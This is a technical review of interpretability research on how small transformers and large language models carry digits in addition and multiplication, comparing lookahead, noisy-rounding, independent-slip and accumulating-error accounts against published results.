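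Removing one attention head in the second layer had the opposite effect. The networks added every necessary carry but also many unnecessary ones. On problems without carries, the tens digit was one too high an average of 69% of the time, although the six networks varied widely. The head seems to help determine where a carry belongs, while the feed-forward layer adds it. An ordinary accuracy test couldn't have separated these two functions.

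*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a similar division in a four-layer network that adds two-digit numbers, after training that limited how many connections its attention heads could use. The first layer matches each answer digit with the corresponding digits of the problem, and the second computes any carry. This evidence comes from attention patterns, so it is weaker than Kruthoff's removal tests.

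Kruthoff's three-digit problems can't distinguish an exact procedure from the two-column rule. Their answers are below 1,000, so a carry can pass through the tens but never through the hundreds, and the two-column rule would also get every answer right. But he also describes one network that learned four-digit addition perfectly, and those problems include carries that pass through two columns, on which the two-column rule fails.

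Harder test sets don't always contain chains either. *Shattered Compositionality* includes a "hard carry" test for small networks that write the last digit first, with problems such as 999 + 999. Every column in that problem sums to 18 and so produces a carry on its own, which means even the adjacent-column rule gives the right answer. Another of its tests uses answers within two of a multiple of 1,000, which are much more likely to involve chains. The networks remained generally accurate on both tests, though less so as the number of operands increased.

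### Larger carries in multiplication

Adding two numbers never produces a carry above 1, but multiplication can. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing any steps. Each column of the answer combines up to four digit products, and the carries in their data reached 30.

The network trained on numbers with their digits run together got 1% of answers right, while the three trained with a space between digits got 89%, 80% and 78%. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the space before each answer digit gives the network somewhere to prepare that digit without also having to represent another one. But they trained only one network without spaces, and they haven't yet tested this explanation against others, such as the extra computation that additional tokens allow.

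In the networks that learned to multiply, the activity at that space forms a ring, and the position around the ring corresponds to the incoming carry. To test whether the network uses this ring, Satariyan and colleagues copied the activity from a problem with a carry of 5 into one with a carry of 10. They matched the two problems as closely as possible on the column's sum before the carry. For one middle column, the digit changed to the one implied by the copied carry in 84% of cases. The same change had much less effect in some other columns, because the network first assembles the carry at a neighbouring position.

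Since the matched pairs usually had equal column sums, the copied activity could represent either the carry or the column total including the carry. Satariyan and colleagues propose repeating the test on pairs whose column sums end in different digits.

These networks keep track of carries but don't multiply exactly. Most of their remaining errors are digits that are one too high or one too low. A carry that is off by one would cause such an error. The network also arranges the digits around a circle, with neighbouring values side by side, so a slightly misplaced digit would cause the same error. We can't tell from the errors alone which of these went wrong.

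### From small networks to language models

The procedure is exact only for numbers of the lengths a network has trained on. Kruthoff trained networks on three-digit sums, with room in the input for longer numbers, and they got only 10–15% of six-digit sums right. The school method works for numbers of any length, so these networks hadn't fully learned it. Adding just 100 six-digit examples to the training data brought accuracy close to perfect, which suggests that the networks could reuse much of what they had learned for short numbers.

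Quirke and colleagues do not claim that their results transfer to large language models, which they say add using different, hybrid circuits. They trained their networks mostly on data altered to include hard cases. A language model learns arithmetic from ordinary text, which has not been altered to make long carry chains common, and it may not read numbers one digit at a time.

Kruthoff looked for the same mechanism in three language models from 2023, using 1,000 four-digit sums. Alpaca 7B got 33% right, Zephyr 7B 85% and Llemma 7B 87%. In each model, removing a pair of attention heads that line up the digits cut accuracy sharply, to 30% for Llemma. Llemma's internal activity also separated sums that needed a carry from those that didn't, as in the small networks. Kruthoff calls this only "suggestive evidence". Carrying mistakes made up 64% of Llemma's errors and 74% of Zephyr's, so even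 if these models contain parts of a column procedure, they don't apply it exactly.

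## The view that language models look one digit ahead

Baeumel and colleagues attribute the carrying errors of language models to the one-digit lookahead rule, under which the carry is a guess when the next column doesn't determine it.

In the first version of their study, Baeumel and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, released in 2023, and Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, both from 2024. In a later version, they replaced Gemma-7B with two other 2024 models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and added results for the larger Llama-3-70B and an experiment on the internal activity of Gemma-2-9B.

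### How the rule guesses a carry

Suppose a model is adding k numbers and is about to write the digit in column i. The rule uses t<sub>i−1</sub>, the sum of the column to the right, but it doesn't know the carry into that column. That carry is at least c<sub>min</sub> = 0 and at most

c<sub>max</sub> = ⌊9k / 10⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The maximum is 1 for two numbers and 3 for four. The rule calculates the carry into column i for both extremes,

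⌊(t<sub>i−1</sub> + c<sub>min</sub>) / 10⌋ and ⌊(t<sub>i−1</sub> + c<sub>max</sub>) / 10⌋,

and picks one of the two results with equal probability. It adds that carry to the sum of column i and writes the last digit of the total.

In 147 + 293, the tens digits sum to 13. Both 13/10 and 14/10 round down to 1, so the rule always carries 1 into the hundreds and correctly gives 4 as the first digit of 440. In 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9. Since 9/10 rounds down to 0 but 10/10 is 1, the rule gives 3 half the time and 4 the other half.

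Guesses become more common when more numbers are added. With two numbers, the rule requires a guess only when the column sum ends in 9, but with four it requires one whenever the sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, for example, the tens digits sum to 28. The tens column therefore carries 2 if it receives no carry from the units and 3 if it receives the maximum, so the first digit could be 8 or 9.

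### Five sets of three-digit sums

To test the rule on two numbers, Baeumel and colleagues wrote five sets of 100 problems that together cover every way a carry can affect the hundreds digit. The table shows how often each model got that digit right. The figures for Gemma-7B come from the first version of the study.

| Test set | Example | Rule | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
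| DS1: no carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| DS2: carry that stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| DS3: carry chain through the tens | 246 + 155 = 401 | 50% | 77% | 68% | 94% | 81% |
| DS4: direct carry from the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| DS5: tens sum to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 50% | 71% | 75% | 80% | 86% |

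The rule correctly predicts where the models have trouble. They rarely miss the first digit when the tens column determines the carry, but miss it much more often when the tens digits sum to 9. DS5 is especially useful here because its problems contain no carries, so a model whose only difficulty was carrying should do as well on them as on DS1.

But the models do too well on DS3 and DS5 for the rule to fully explain their answers. If a model ignored the ones column, it would add a carry with some probability p whenever the tens digits summed to 9. It would then be right with probability p on DS3, where the carry is due, and 1 − p on DS5, where it isn't. The two accuracies should therefore add up to about 100%, however strongly the model prefers one guess. The actual totals are 143% for Gemma-2-2B, 148% for Mistral-7B, 167% for Gemma-7B and 174% for Gemma-2-9B. With 100 problems in each set,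 chance would rarely move the total by more than about 14 points.

The models must therefore get some information from the ones column before they write the hundreds digit. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2-9B does better than expected on DS3 because it tends to add a carry when unsure, but this can't fully explain the results. A blind preference strong enough to give 94% on DS3 would give only 6% on DS5, where the model got 80%.

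A small change to the rule would fit the figures. Suppose a model correctly uses the ones column in a fraction q of these problems and guesses in the rest. The two accuracies then add up to 1 + q, so q is 0.43 for Gemma-2-2B, 0.48 for Mistral-7B and 0.74 for Gemma-2-9B. When Gemma-2-9B guesses, it would add a carry about 77% of the time, which is consistent with the preference that Baeumel and colleagues suspected. However, this calculation doesn't show that the models switch between knowing and guessing, because noise in the estimate of a carry, which Wen and colleagues propose, could also produce accuracies between 50% and 100%.

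The models' wrong answers also differ from those the rule predicts. If the rule gets the first digit of 246 + 155 wrong, it should write 301, because it can still work out the tens digit from the ones column. Baeumel and colleagues report that the models tend to write 391 instead. On 256 + 142, a wrong first digit leads to 400 rather than 498. In both cases, the later digits bring the answer closer to the correct one. A model that never carried would also write 391, but Mistral-7B got every problem in DS2 right, so it does carry. The rule may describe how a model starts an answer, but it would need an additional part to describe how the model continues after a mistake.

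### What the internal activity contains

Baeumel and colleagues arrived at the rule by examining the models' internal activity. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a particular piece of information from that activity. Each probe predicted one digit of the answer from the activity just before the model wrote the first digit. They trained the probes on 4,500 problems and tested them on 500 others.

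In Mistral-7B and the Gemma-2 models, the probes identified the hundreds digit with high accuracy. They did less well on the tens digit and worst on the ones digit, where their accuracy was below 24% at every layer, compared with about 10% for random guessing. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the models don't use the ones column when they write the hundreds digit.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can carry correctly by computing only whether the ones column sums to 10 or more, without computing the ones digit of the answer. The ones digits of 147 + 255 and 141 + 251 are both 2, but only the first problem produces a carry from the ones. A model could represent that difference clearly even if a probe for the ones digit performed poorly. A probe trained to detect the carry out of the ones column would be a fairer test, particularly on problems whose tens digits sum to 9.

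The later version adds an intervention on Gemma-2-9B. The intervention builds on *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), in which some of the same researchers identified separate sets of feed-forward neurons for different digits of the answer. Gemma-2-9B has a clear set for the hundreds and a weaker one for the tens, but none for the ones. Baeumel and colleagues suspected that the tens set also signals whether to add a carry to the hundreds.

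To test whether the tens neurons also transmit the carry, the researchers used pairs of problems such as 347 + 231 = 578 and 347 + 482 = 829. Only the second has a carry from the tens to the hundreds. They copied the activity of the tens neurons in layers 28 to 31 from the second problem into the first. If those neurons affect only the tens digit, the first digit of the first problem's answer should still be 5. If they also transmit the carry, it should become 6.

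Over 200 such tests, the probability of the original digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the digit one higher rose by 48.8 points. These neurons therefore help pass along a carry from the next column. Copying their activity still left the original digit with a substantial share of its probability, which suggests that other parts of the model also pass along the carry.

This is good evidence that the model looks at least one digit ahead, but not that it looks no further, because an exact procedure also has to carry from the tens to the hundreds. The tens digits in the two example problems sum to 7 and 12, so the ones column can't affect the carry into the hundreds in either. A stronger test would copy from 347 + 255 = 602 into 342 + 251 = 593. The tens digits sum to 9 in both, so only the ones column determines whether a carry reaches the hundreds. If the neurons transmit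 nothing from the ones column, the first digit of the answer should stay at 5.

The experiment's status is also slightly unclear. The abstract that Baeumel and colleagues published in the BlackboxNLP workshop proceedings in November 2025 doesn't mention it, although the abstract of the longer version does.

### Models that write three digits at once

Llama-3-8B got between 99% and 100% of first digits right on all five sets, including the carry chains. It must compute all three digits in one forward pass, and the probes could identify all three in its internal activity. This shows that a language model can follow a carry through a column in a single pass. If Mistral-7B fails to do so, the number of steps available in one pass is unlikely to be the only reason.

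Baeumel and colleagues therefore tested Llama-3 on six-digit numbers, whose sums take two tokens. The model writes the first three digits before it has to produce the last three. If it looks one digit ahead, it should take account of the hundreds column when it writes the thousands digit, but not the tens column. They wrote three more sets of 100 problems:

- **DS6** has no carries and no columns that sum to 9, as in 111,234 + 111,514 = 222,748.
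- **DS7** has a direct carry from the hundreds to the thousands, as in 111,721 + 111,435 = 223,156.
- **DS8** has a carry that starts in the tens and passes through the hundreds to the thousands, as in 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016.

Llama-3-8B's reported accuracy on DS8 drops sharply at the thousands digit, where the rule predicts it. Llama-3-70B shows the same drop. It got the thousands digit right on 79% of problems in DS6, 67% in DS7 and 48% in DS8.

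The drop is real, but the figures fit the rule only loosely. The rule predicts no difference between DS6 and DS7, but Llama-3-70B was 12 points worse on DS7. The model also got each digit right only 70% to 79% of the time on DS6, where there is nothing to carry, so something other than carrying is evidently causing many errors. If those errors alone would leave the thousands digit right 67% to 79% of the time, guessing the carry should lower that to about 34% to 40%, somewhat below the observed 48%.

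The six-digit sets also lack a counterpart to DS5, in which the hundreds digits sum to 9 but no carry arrives. Without it, we can't add the two accuracies, as we did for Mistral-7B, to see whether Llama-3 uses the tens column. A model that never used that column and one that often did could both score 48% on DS8 if they differed in how often they added a carry in uncertain cases.

### The predicted accuracies

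Baeumel and colleagues call the rule an upper bound on how well the models can do. For sums of two numbers, the later version of their paper still gives the bound as 97.4% of first digits, not the corrected figure of 95%.

| Model | No worked example in the prompt | One worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.8% | 99.2% |

Gemma-2-9B exceeds even the uncorrected bound, by far more than chance would explain with 5,000 problems. Mistral-7B also exceeds the corrected bound when given an example. In the first version of the study, three of the four first-digit accuracies on problems with two numbers were above 95%.

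An accuracy close to the predicted 95% wouldn't confirm the rule, because the errors could have other causes. Mistral-7B missed 6% of first digits on random problems without an example. Its accuracies on DS3 and DS5, weighted by how often such problems occur, account for errors on only about 2.6% of problems. More than half of its first-digit errors must therefore have another cause, even though it made none in the 300 problems of DS1, DS2 and DS4.

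A model with one digit of lookahead can also do better than the coin flip. The ones column produces a carry in only 45% of random problems, so a model that never added a carry when the tens digits summed to 9 would get 95.5% of first digits right. It would do slightly better on these test problems, because their answers never reach 1,000.

With four numbers, the difference is much larger. If the tens digits sum to 29, a carry of at least 1 from the ones column is enough to reach 30, which happens 93% of the time. If they sum to 27, a carry of 3 is needed, which happens only 2% of the time. A model that used only the tens column but always chose the more likely carry would be right about 95% of the time, while the coin-flipping rule would be right 85% of the time. Reporting errors separately for each column sum would show whether models choose between carries at random or choose the more likely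 one.

### Adding up to eleven numbers

The rule is mainly meant to explain why language models do much worse when they add more numbers. Baeumel and colleagues tested models on 5,000 problems for each number of operands from two to eleven, using three-digit operands between 100 and 899.

Their prediction for each case again treats every possible column sum as equally likely. The correction is simple. When the digits are random, the last digit of a column sum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, and c<sub>max</sub> of those ten digits force the rule to guess. It guesses wrongly half the time, so its accuracy should be

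1 − c<sub>max</sub> / 20.

The table compares both predictions with first-digit accuracies from the first version of the study, in which the models saw no worked example.

| Numbers added | Published prediction | Corrected prediction | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 94.6% | 97.1% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 90% | 87.8% | 85.1% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 79.2% | 83.4% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 80% | 72.3% | 80.4% |
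| 6 | 77.3% | 75% | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| 7 | 71.9% | 70% | 50.7% | 35.7% |
| 8 | 66.4% | 65% | 43.6% | 15.8% |
| 9 | 61.0% | 60% | 29.6% | 11.6% |
| 10 | 55.5% | 55% | 16.1% | 10.5% |
| 11 | 54.0% | 55% | 5.4% | 12.2% |

The published 54.0% for eleven numbers is an arithmetic error, since the fraction given for it equals 55%. The correction lowers the other predictions by up to 2.8 points, bringing them closer to most of the results for three to five numbers. Sums of four such numbers usually reach the thousands, so the first digit depends on the hundreds column rather than the tens. Operands from 100 to 899 have hundreds digits from 1 to 8 rather than 0 to 9, but the prediction is still about 85%.

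Both models fall well below the prediction from six or seven numbers onwards. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge a shortfall for eight to eleven numbers and suspect that the models saw few such sums in training. Carrying can't be the main problem with sums this long, because almost half of all sums of eleven such numbers lie between 5,000 and 5,999, and a model that always wrote 5 as the first digit would do far better than either model.

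Even with four numbers, the rule leaves many errors unexplained. A model using it has to estimate the carries into the thousands and the hundreds, and should get both right about 72% of the time (0.85 × 0.85). If the model also estimates the carry into the tens, as the formula literally requires, it should get 61% of whole answers right. Mistral-7B got 41.7% right and Gemma-7B got 37.6%.

A decline in accuracy as more numbers are added is also weak evidence for this rule, because larger carries and longer prompts could make the task harder for almost any imperfect procedure. DS3 and DS5 test the rule more directly, and the models' answers there reflect more information about the ones column than the rule allows.

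Baeumel and colleagues haven't tested whether the same limit applies to subtraction, or whether training on problems that need more lookahead would remove it. They also leave open whether models learn the limit specifically for arithmetic or have similar trouble planning other kinds of text. The first version of the paper listed model size as another open question. The results for Llama-3-70B partly answer it, but only for models that write three digits at a time. Among models that write one digit at a time, the largest they tested, Gemma-2-9B, also departed furthest from the rule.

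## The view that models follow a sound procedure with noise

Mistral-7B gets the first digit right on 77% of problems like 246 + 155, which is above the 50% expected from a coin flip but below the 100% expected from an exact procedure. Perhaps the model has a sound procedure but carries it out imprecisely. This idea has three versions, which predict different errors.

| Version | Which digits go wrong | Effect of longer numbers |
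|---|---|---|
| Noisy rounding | Digits where the columns to the right only just produce a carry, or only just fail to | None, unless the noise grows |
| Independent slips | Digits next to a column that totals 9 or 10, all equally often | Each extra close carry lowers accuracy by the same factor |
| Accumulating error | No particular digit | Accuracy stays near 100% up to some length, then falls quickly |

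### Rounding a noisy estimate

Wen and colleagues propose that a model estimates the carry potential and rounds it down to get the carry. For column i, the potential is

Φ<sub>i</sub> = t<sub>i−1</sub>/10 + t<sub>i−2</sub>/100 + t<sub>i−3</sub>/1000 + …

In their example, 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits sum to 14 and the ones digits to 11. The potential for the hundreds digit is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. The hundreds digits sum to 5, and adding the carry gives 6, the first digit of the answer, 651.

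Rounding the exact potential always gives the right carry. But suppose the model's estimate includes random noise, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If d is the fractional part of the potential, the chance of a wrong carry is

P(error) = Q(d/σ) + Q((1 − d)/σ),

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. Q(d/σ) is the chance that the noise removes a carry, and Q((1 − d)/σ) is the chance that it adds one.

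With σ = 0.05, the chance of an error is about 34% when the potential is 0.02 from a whole number and 2% when it is 0.10 away. At a potential of 1.51, the chance is practically zero. Errors should therefore cluster where the potential is close to a whole number, with digits one too low just above it and one too high just below.

Taken literally, the formula makes absurd predictions. In 25 + 15, the potential for the tens digit is exactly 1, so any noise would lose the carry half the time. In 201 + 101, the potential for the hundreds digit is 0.02, and the noise could push the carry down to −1. A usable candidate must therefore restrict the carry to possible values and probably needs less noise near the right-hand end. Wen and colleagues do find that the first and last digits of the answer depart from the usual pattern.

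### How well noisy rounding fits

Wen and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model that writes one digit per token, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They began the model's reply with the problem and an equals sign, so it had to answer directly. They stopped the model at its first wrong digit, so no recorded error could result from an earlier one.

Off-by-one errors were most common where the potential was near a whole number and rarest near the halfway points. The formula accounted for 80% of the variation in the error rate, with σ at about 0.05. Of 705 errors analyzed, 93% were off by one. Two other 2025 models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, showed the same pattern, though the formula fit them somewhat less closely. σ was again about 0.05 for Qwen3-8B on twelve-digit numbers and about 0.07 for Gemma-3-4B on ten-digit numbers.

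The noise in Qwen3-4B grew from 0.05 when adding three numbers to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. At 0.25, the noise should cause errors about 5% of the time even when the potential is halfway between two whole numbers. The growing noise could also explain why models do worse as they add more numbers, a decline that Baeumel and colleagues attribute to limited lookahead.

A fitted curve can have the right shape and still fail to account for many of the errors. For long random numbers, the fractional part of the potential is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average error rate per digit should be about 0.8σ, or 4% when σ is 0.05. If errors at different digits are independent, we can estimate how many answers each model should get entirely right.

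| Model | Numbers added | Fitted noise | Whole answers right, predicted | Whole answers right, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Three of ten digits | 0.05 | 67% | 28% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Three of ten digits | 0.07 | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | Three of twelve digits | 0.05 | 61% | 56% |

The prediction is close for Qwen3-8B, but the fitted noise explains fewer than half of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers. Nearly all of Qwen3-4B's errors are off by one, so the unexplained ones must mostly be off by one too. They may occur at the ends of the answer, where the pattern changes, or further from the boundaries than the formula allows.

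Baeumel and colleagues' five test sets offer a separate check. The table shows what noisy rounding predicts for the hundreds digit, assuming random digits within each set, a carry of 0 or 1, and the noise level of 0.05 from Qwen3-4B.

| Test set | Noisy rounding | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS1: no carry | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| DS2: carry that stops at the tens | 98% | 96% | 100% | 99% |
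| DS3: carry chain through the tens | 68% | 68% | 77% | 94% |
| DS4: direct carry from the tens | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| DS5: tens sum to 9, no carry | 76% | 75% | 71% | 80% |

The match with Gemma-2-2B is surprisingly close given that the noise level comes from a different model adding three long numbers, and some of it must be luck. The one-digit lookahead rule matches much less closely.

Gemma-2-9B doesn't fit this view. Noise large enough to explain its 80% on DS5 would give about 72% on DS3, where the model got 94%. To explain both scores, the noise would have to push the estimate up more often than down.

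Sorting the DS3 results by the problems' ones digits would help distinguish noisy rounding from a mixture of correct answers and guesses. Noise should cause many more errors on problems like 246 + 155 than on ones like 259 + 149, while guessing on a random share of problems should produce the same error rate on both.

### Is there a continuous carry inside the model?

Wen and colleagues also looked for the carry potential in the models' internal activity. In the final layer of Qwen3-4B, activity forms ten main clusters, one for each digit the model might write. Problems with the same column sum form a path through neighbouring clusters, ordered by carry potential, and most errors lie between clusters. The ordering also appears in the original 2,560-dimensional activity, so it isn't an artefact of the two-dimensional plots.

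Probes trained on the same layer identified the last digit of the column sum 98.6% of the time and the incoming carry 96.8% of the time. A probe for the carry potential gave the right carry 92.1% of the time when its output was rounded down. Wen and colleagues then computed digits from the decoded column sum and carry potential, with 86.7% accuracy. Supplying the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%. The model's carry therefore seems less reliable than its column sum, although some of the errors could come from the probes.

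They also intervened on the model's activity. For columns whose sum ends in 3, a carry of 1 gives the digit 4 and a carry of 2 gives 5. They calculated the direction from the average activity in the first case to the average in the second, and pushed the activity on individual problems along it. When the model had wrongly written 5 at a potential of 1.96, a push of 0.1 towards 4 corrected it. When the model had correctly written 4 at a potential of 1.62, changing the digit to 5 took a push of about 0.5.

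Noisy rounding predicts this, but so do other accounts. The experimenters intervened in the final layer, just before the model outputs a digit, and an intervention there should more easily change the answer of any model that gives 4 and 5 similar probabilities. The activity might represent the model's confidence that a carry of 2 is due, rather than a running total of the columns to the right. Potentials such as 1.3 and 1.7 distinguish these two quantities, because the correct carry is equally clear at both but the total differs. The smooth ordering by potential favours a running total, but an intervention in an earlier layer, where the model first works out the carry, would be better evidence. Probes first detect both the column sum and the carry around layer 24 of 36.

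Noisy rounding and the exact column procedure may also describe the same kind of network at different stages of training. Wen and colleagues examined small addition networks from Quirke and colleagues' work. A network that hadn't finished training made errors near whole-number potentials, as the language models did. The digit clusters were more clearly separated in a fully trained network.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't traced the circuit that computes the carry potential, and that their method relies on models that write one digit per token. They focused mainly on addition, but *Close enough?* (2026) applies the potential to errors in multiplication.

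### Independent slips at close carries

Bie and colleagues give a simpler account, in which a model works through the answer from left to right and is at risk only at close carries. At each one it makes an error with probability p, whatever happened at the others. A problem with n close carries therefore comes out right with probability

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

They gave each model 100 random problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits. The two errors that match their close-carry signature (a digit that is 1 too high next to a column total of 9, and a digit that is 1 too low next to a column total of 10) were much more common than any other pairing of a digit error with a column total.

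Close carry errors and misalignments together account for 92.4% of errors for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% for Claude Opus 4.1, 77.5% for GPT-4o, 62.9% for GPT-5, 60.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 55.6% for Gemma 3 27B. Bie and colleagues report these figures only for the two kinds combined. Most errors were close carry errors for Claude Opus 4.1 but misalignments for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, 9,890 wrong answers matched the close-carry signature, and 543 of them also matched misalignment.

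To test whether the slips are independent, they selected problems with exactly 15 close carries, which typically have about 75 digits. They kept only the answers that were correct or contained a close carry error, and set p for each model to match its error rate on these problems. They then counted how many close carries each model got right before its first error. If the slips are independent, the chance of exactly i correct close carries before the first error is p(1 − p)<sup>i</sup>.

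The observed counts were often close to this prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. But several models failed at the last close carry less often than predicted. Bie and colleagues link this to a general improvement in accuracy on the rightmost digits.

The test is fairly weak when p is small. If p is 5%, a model should get 46% of these problems right. Its first error should fall on the first close carry in 5% of problems and on the fifteenth in 2.4%. The predicted counts fall so gradually that a modest change in the slip rate along the answer would be hard to see.

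The close-carry signature also fits noisy rounding. When a column totals 9, the carry potential for the next digit is between 0.90 and 1.00, and when it totals 10, the carry potential is between 1.00 and 1.10. Every close carry is therefore within 0.10 of the boundary at 1.00, where noisy rounding predicts most errors. With σ = 0.05, noisy rounding predicts error rates that fall from 50% at the boundary to 2% at a distance of 0.10, while the independent-slip account predicts the same rate throughout that range. Bie and colleagues sort errors only by the total of the adjacent column, so their published analysis can't distinguish the two accounts, but sorting the same answers by carry potential would.

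### Error that builds up with length

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) traces errors to the attention heads. Ideally, the heads would copy only the two digits being added and the carry. If they also pick up a little from irrelevant digits, the resulting error can grow as the numbers get longer.

They represent the error as a vector with q components, each normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation proportional to c, the length of the task. The answer is right as long as the largest error during the task stays below a threshold. The accuracy is then

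a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where Γ is the gamma function and γ is the lower incomplete gamma function. Equivalently, a is the probability that the squares of q independent standard normal variables add up to less than q/(rc²). The parameter r measures how noisy the model is, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. Accuracy starts to fall steeply as c approaches 1/√r.

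When q is 2, the formula simplifies to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table uses this version with r = 0.004, close to the values fitted to DeepSeek R1 on addition (q = 2.3 and r = 0.0039). For comparison, the third column assumes a constant slip rate per digit, chosen to give the same accuracy at ten digits.

| Digits | Accumulating error | Constant slip rate | Slip rate per digit needed to match accumulating error |
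|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 99.9% | 96% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 92% | 92% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 46% | 84% | 3.8% |
| 40 | 14% | 71% | 4.7% |

Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all from 2025, with thinking switched on. They used about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks:

- reversing a list
- applying a chain of linear formulas to a number
- finding the largest sum of non-adjacent items in a list
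- solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle
- adding two decimal numbers
- adding two decimal numbers by a dictated method
- adding two binary numbers
- multiplying a number by 7,869

The formula fitted nearly all the results well, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary decimal addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that the model used different algorithms for different lengths.

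They tested this with a new prompt that spelled out the algorithm. The prompt avoided the word "addition" and told the model to split each number into a list of digits, reverse the lists, pair up the digits, add each pair, pass the carries along, reverse the result and join the digits together, writing out every step. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the predicted curve.

The recovery is consistent with their explanation, but the prompt changed more than the choice of algorithm. Writing the digits in lists and pairing them also makes it harder to misalign the numbers, and Bie and colleagues found that misalignment caused most of the same model's errors. A prompt that paired the digits but left the rest of the method open could help separate these explanations. The fitted value of q under the dictated method was only 0.56, which makes little sense if q is the number of competing tokens.

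The good fits don't establish the proposed mechanism either. Raju and Netrapalli assume that errors from different parts of the text reinforce one another, so the typical combined error grows in proportion to c. If the errors were unrelated, it would grow only with the square root of c. Both assumptions fitted the data equally well on average, and Raju and Netrapalli chose the first because its values of q were easier to interpret.

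### Why the tests of independence disagree

Raju and Netrapalli reject the idea that errors are independent slips, because accuracy doesn't fall by a constant factor with each additional token. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*. They measured whole-answer accuracy at different lengths, producing 19 curves, including addition curves for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A constant error rate per step fitted all 19 badly, because accuracy stayed high on short problems and then dropped sharply.

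Carrying can't be the whole cause of the collapse. Hou and colleagues found it even when models only had to replace each letter of a string with the next one in the alphabet, a task in which no letter affects any other. They also compared four formulas for the collapse and none was clearly best, so the shape of the collapse is weak evidence for any one mechanism. Their prompts contained ten problems each, so the models were handling much more text than the length of a single problem suggests.

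Bie and colleagues found independence a fair fit because they looked only at where the first close carry error falls in problems with the same number of close carries and roughly the same length. They left out misalignments and every other kind of error. Raju and Netrapalli, and Hou and colleagues, instead count any wrong answer and compare problems of different lengths.

Both findings can be true if a model makes independent slips within each problem, at a rate that rises with the length of the problem. In the table above, a slip rate of 0.9% per digit at ten digits and 3.8% at twenty gives exactly the accuracies that the accumulating-error formula predicts. Repeating Bie and colleagues' test on problems with 5, 10 and 15 close carries would show whether p changes. Varying the number of close carries while keeping the number of digits fixed would be better still, because a rise in p could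 then come only from the extra close carries.

Some of the disagreement may also come from whether the models could think before answering. Raju and Netrapalli's models could work through the sum in writing first, so their errors include mistakes in copying digits and keeping track of steps. Bie and colleagues asked for just the answer but don't report whether the models could think first. Running the same experiment on one model with thinking switched on and off would show how much of the disagreement comes from this.

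All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. One informal check, *LLM Mental Math*, includes models from 2026, but it tests multiplication. It gave each model seven problems five times each. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. The hardest problem was 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, whose digit patterns make it a likely candidate for memorisation. Perfect scores leave no errors to compare with any of the three versions, so tests on these models would need longer numbers with carry potentials very close to 1.

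## The view that models combine partial rules and periodic codes

The accounts so far all describe work on columns of digits. But a model that reads 36 and 59 as one token each never receives separate digits, so there is no obvious reason for it to add column by column. Researchers who looked inside such models as they answered short sums found parts that each capture one fact about the answer, such as its rough size or last digit, and these facts determine the answer only when combined.

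These accounts are based mostly on problems that the models got right, so they don't include a list of expected mistakes. We can derive one by working out what a model would write if one of the facts were wrong or missing.

### Many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four models from 2021 to 2024: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. They used interventions to find which neurons (single units in the feed-forward layers) mattered most for arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for correct answers, and 91% of these matched at least one simple rule. A typical neuron becomes active when:

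- one of the numbers, or the answer, lies in a certain range
- one of them leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 after division by 5
- one of them has a certain digit pattern, such as ending in 64
- the two numbers are equal

Before writing a token, a model scores every token in its vocabulary, and it normally writes the one with the highest score. Many of these neurons raise the scores of numbers that fit their rule. On 226 − 68, for example, one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180. Suppose a second neuron does the same for numbers ending in 8. Both neurons would raise the scores of only 158, 168 and 178. Of these three, a third neuron for numbers with a 5 in the tens place would raise only the score of 158, the correct answer.

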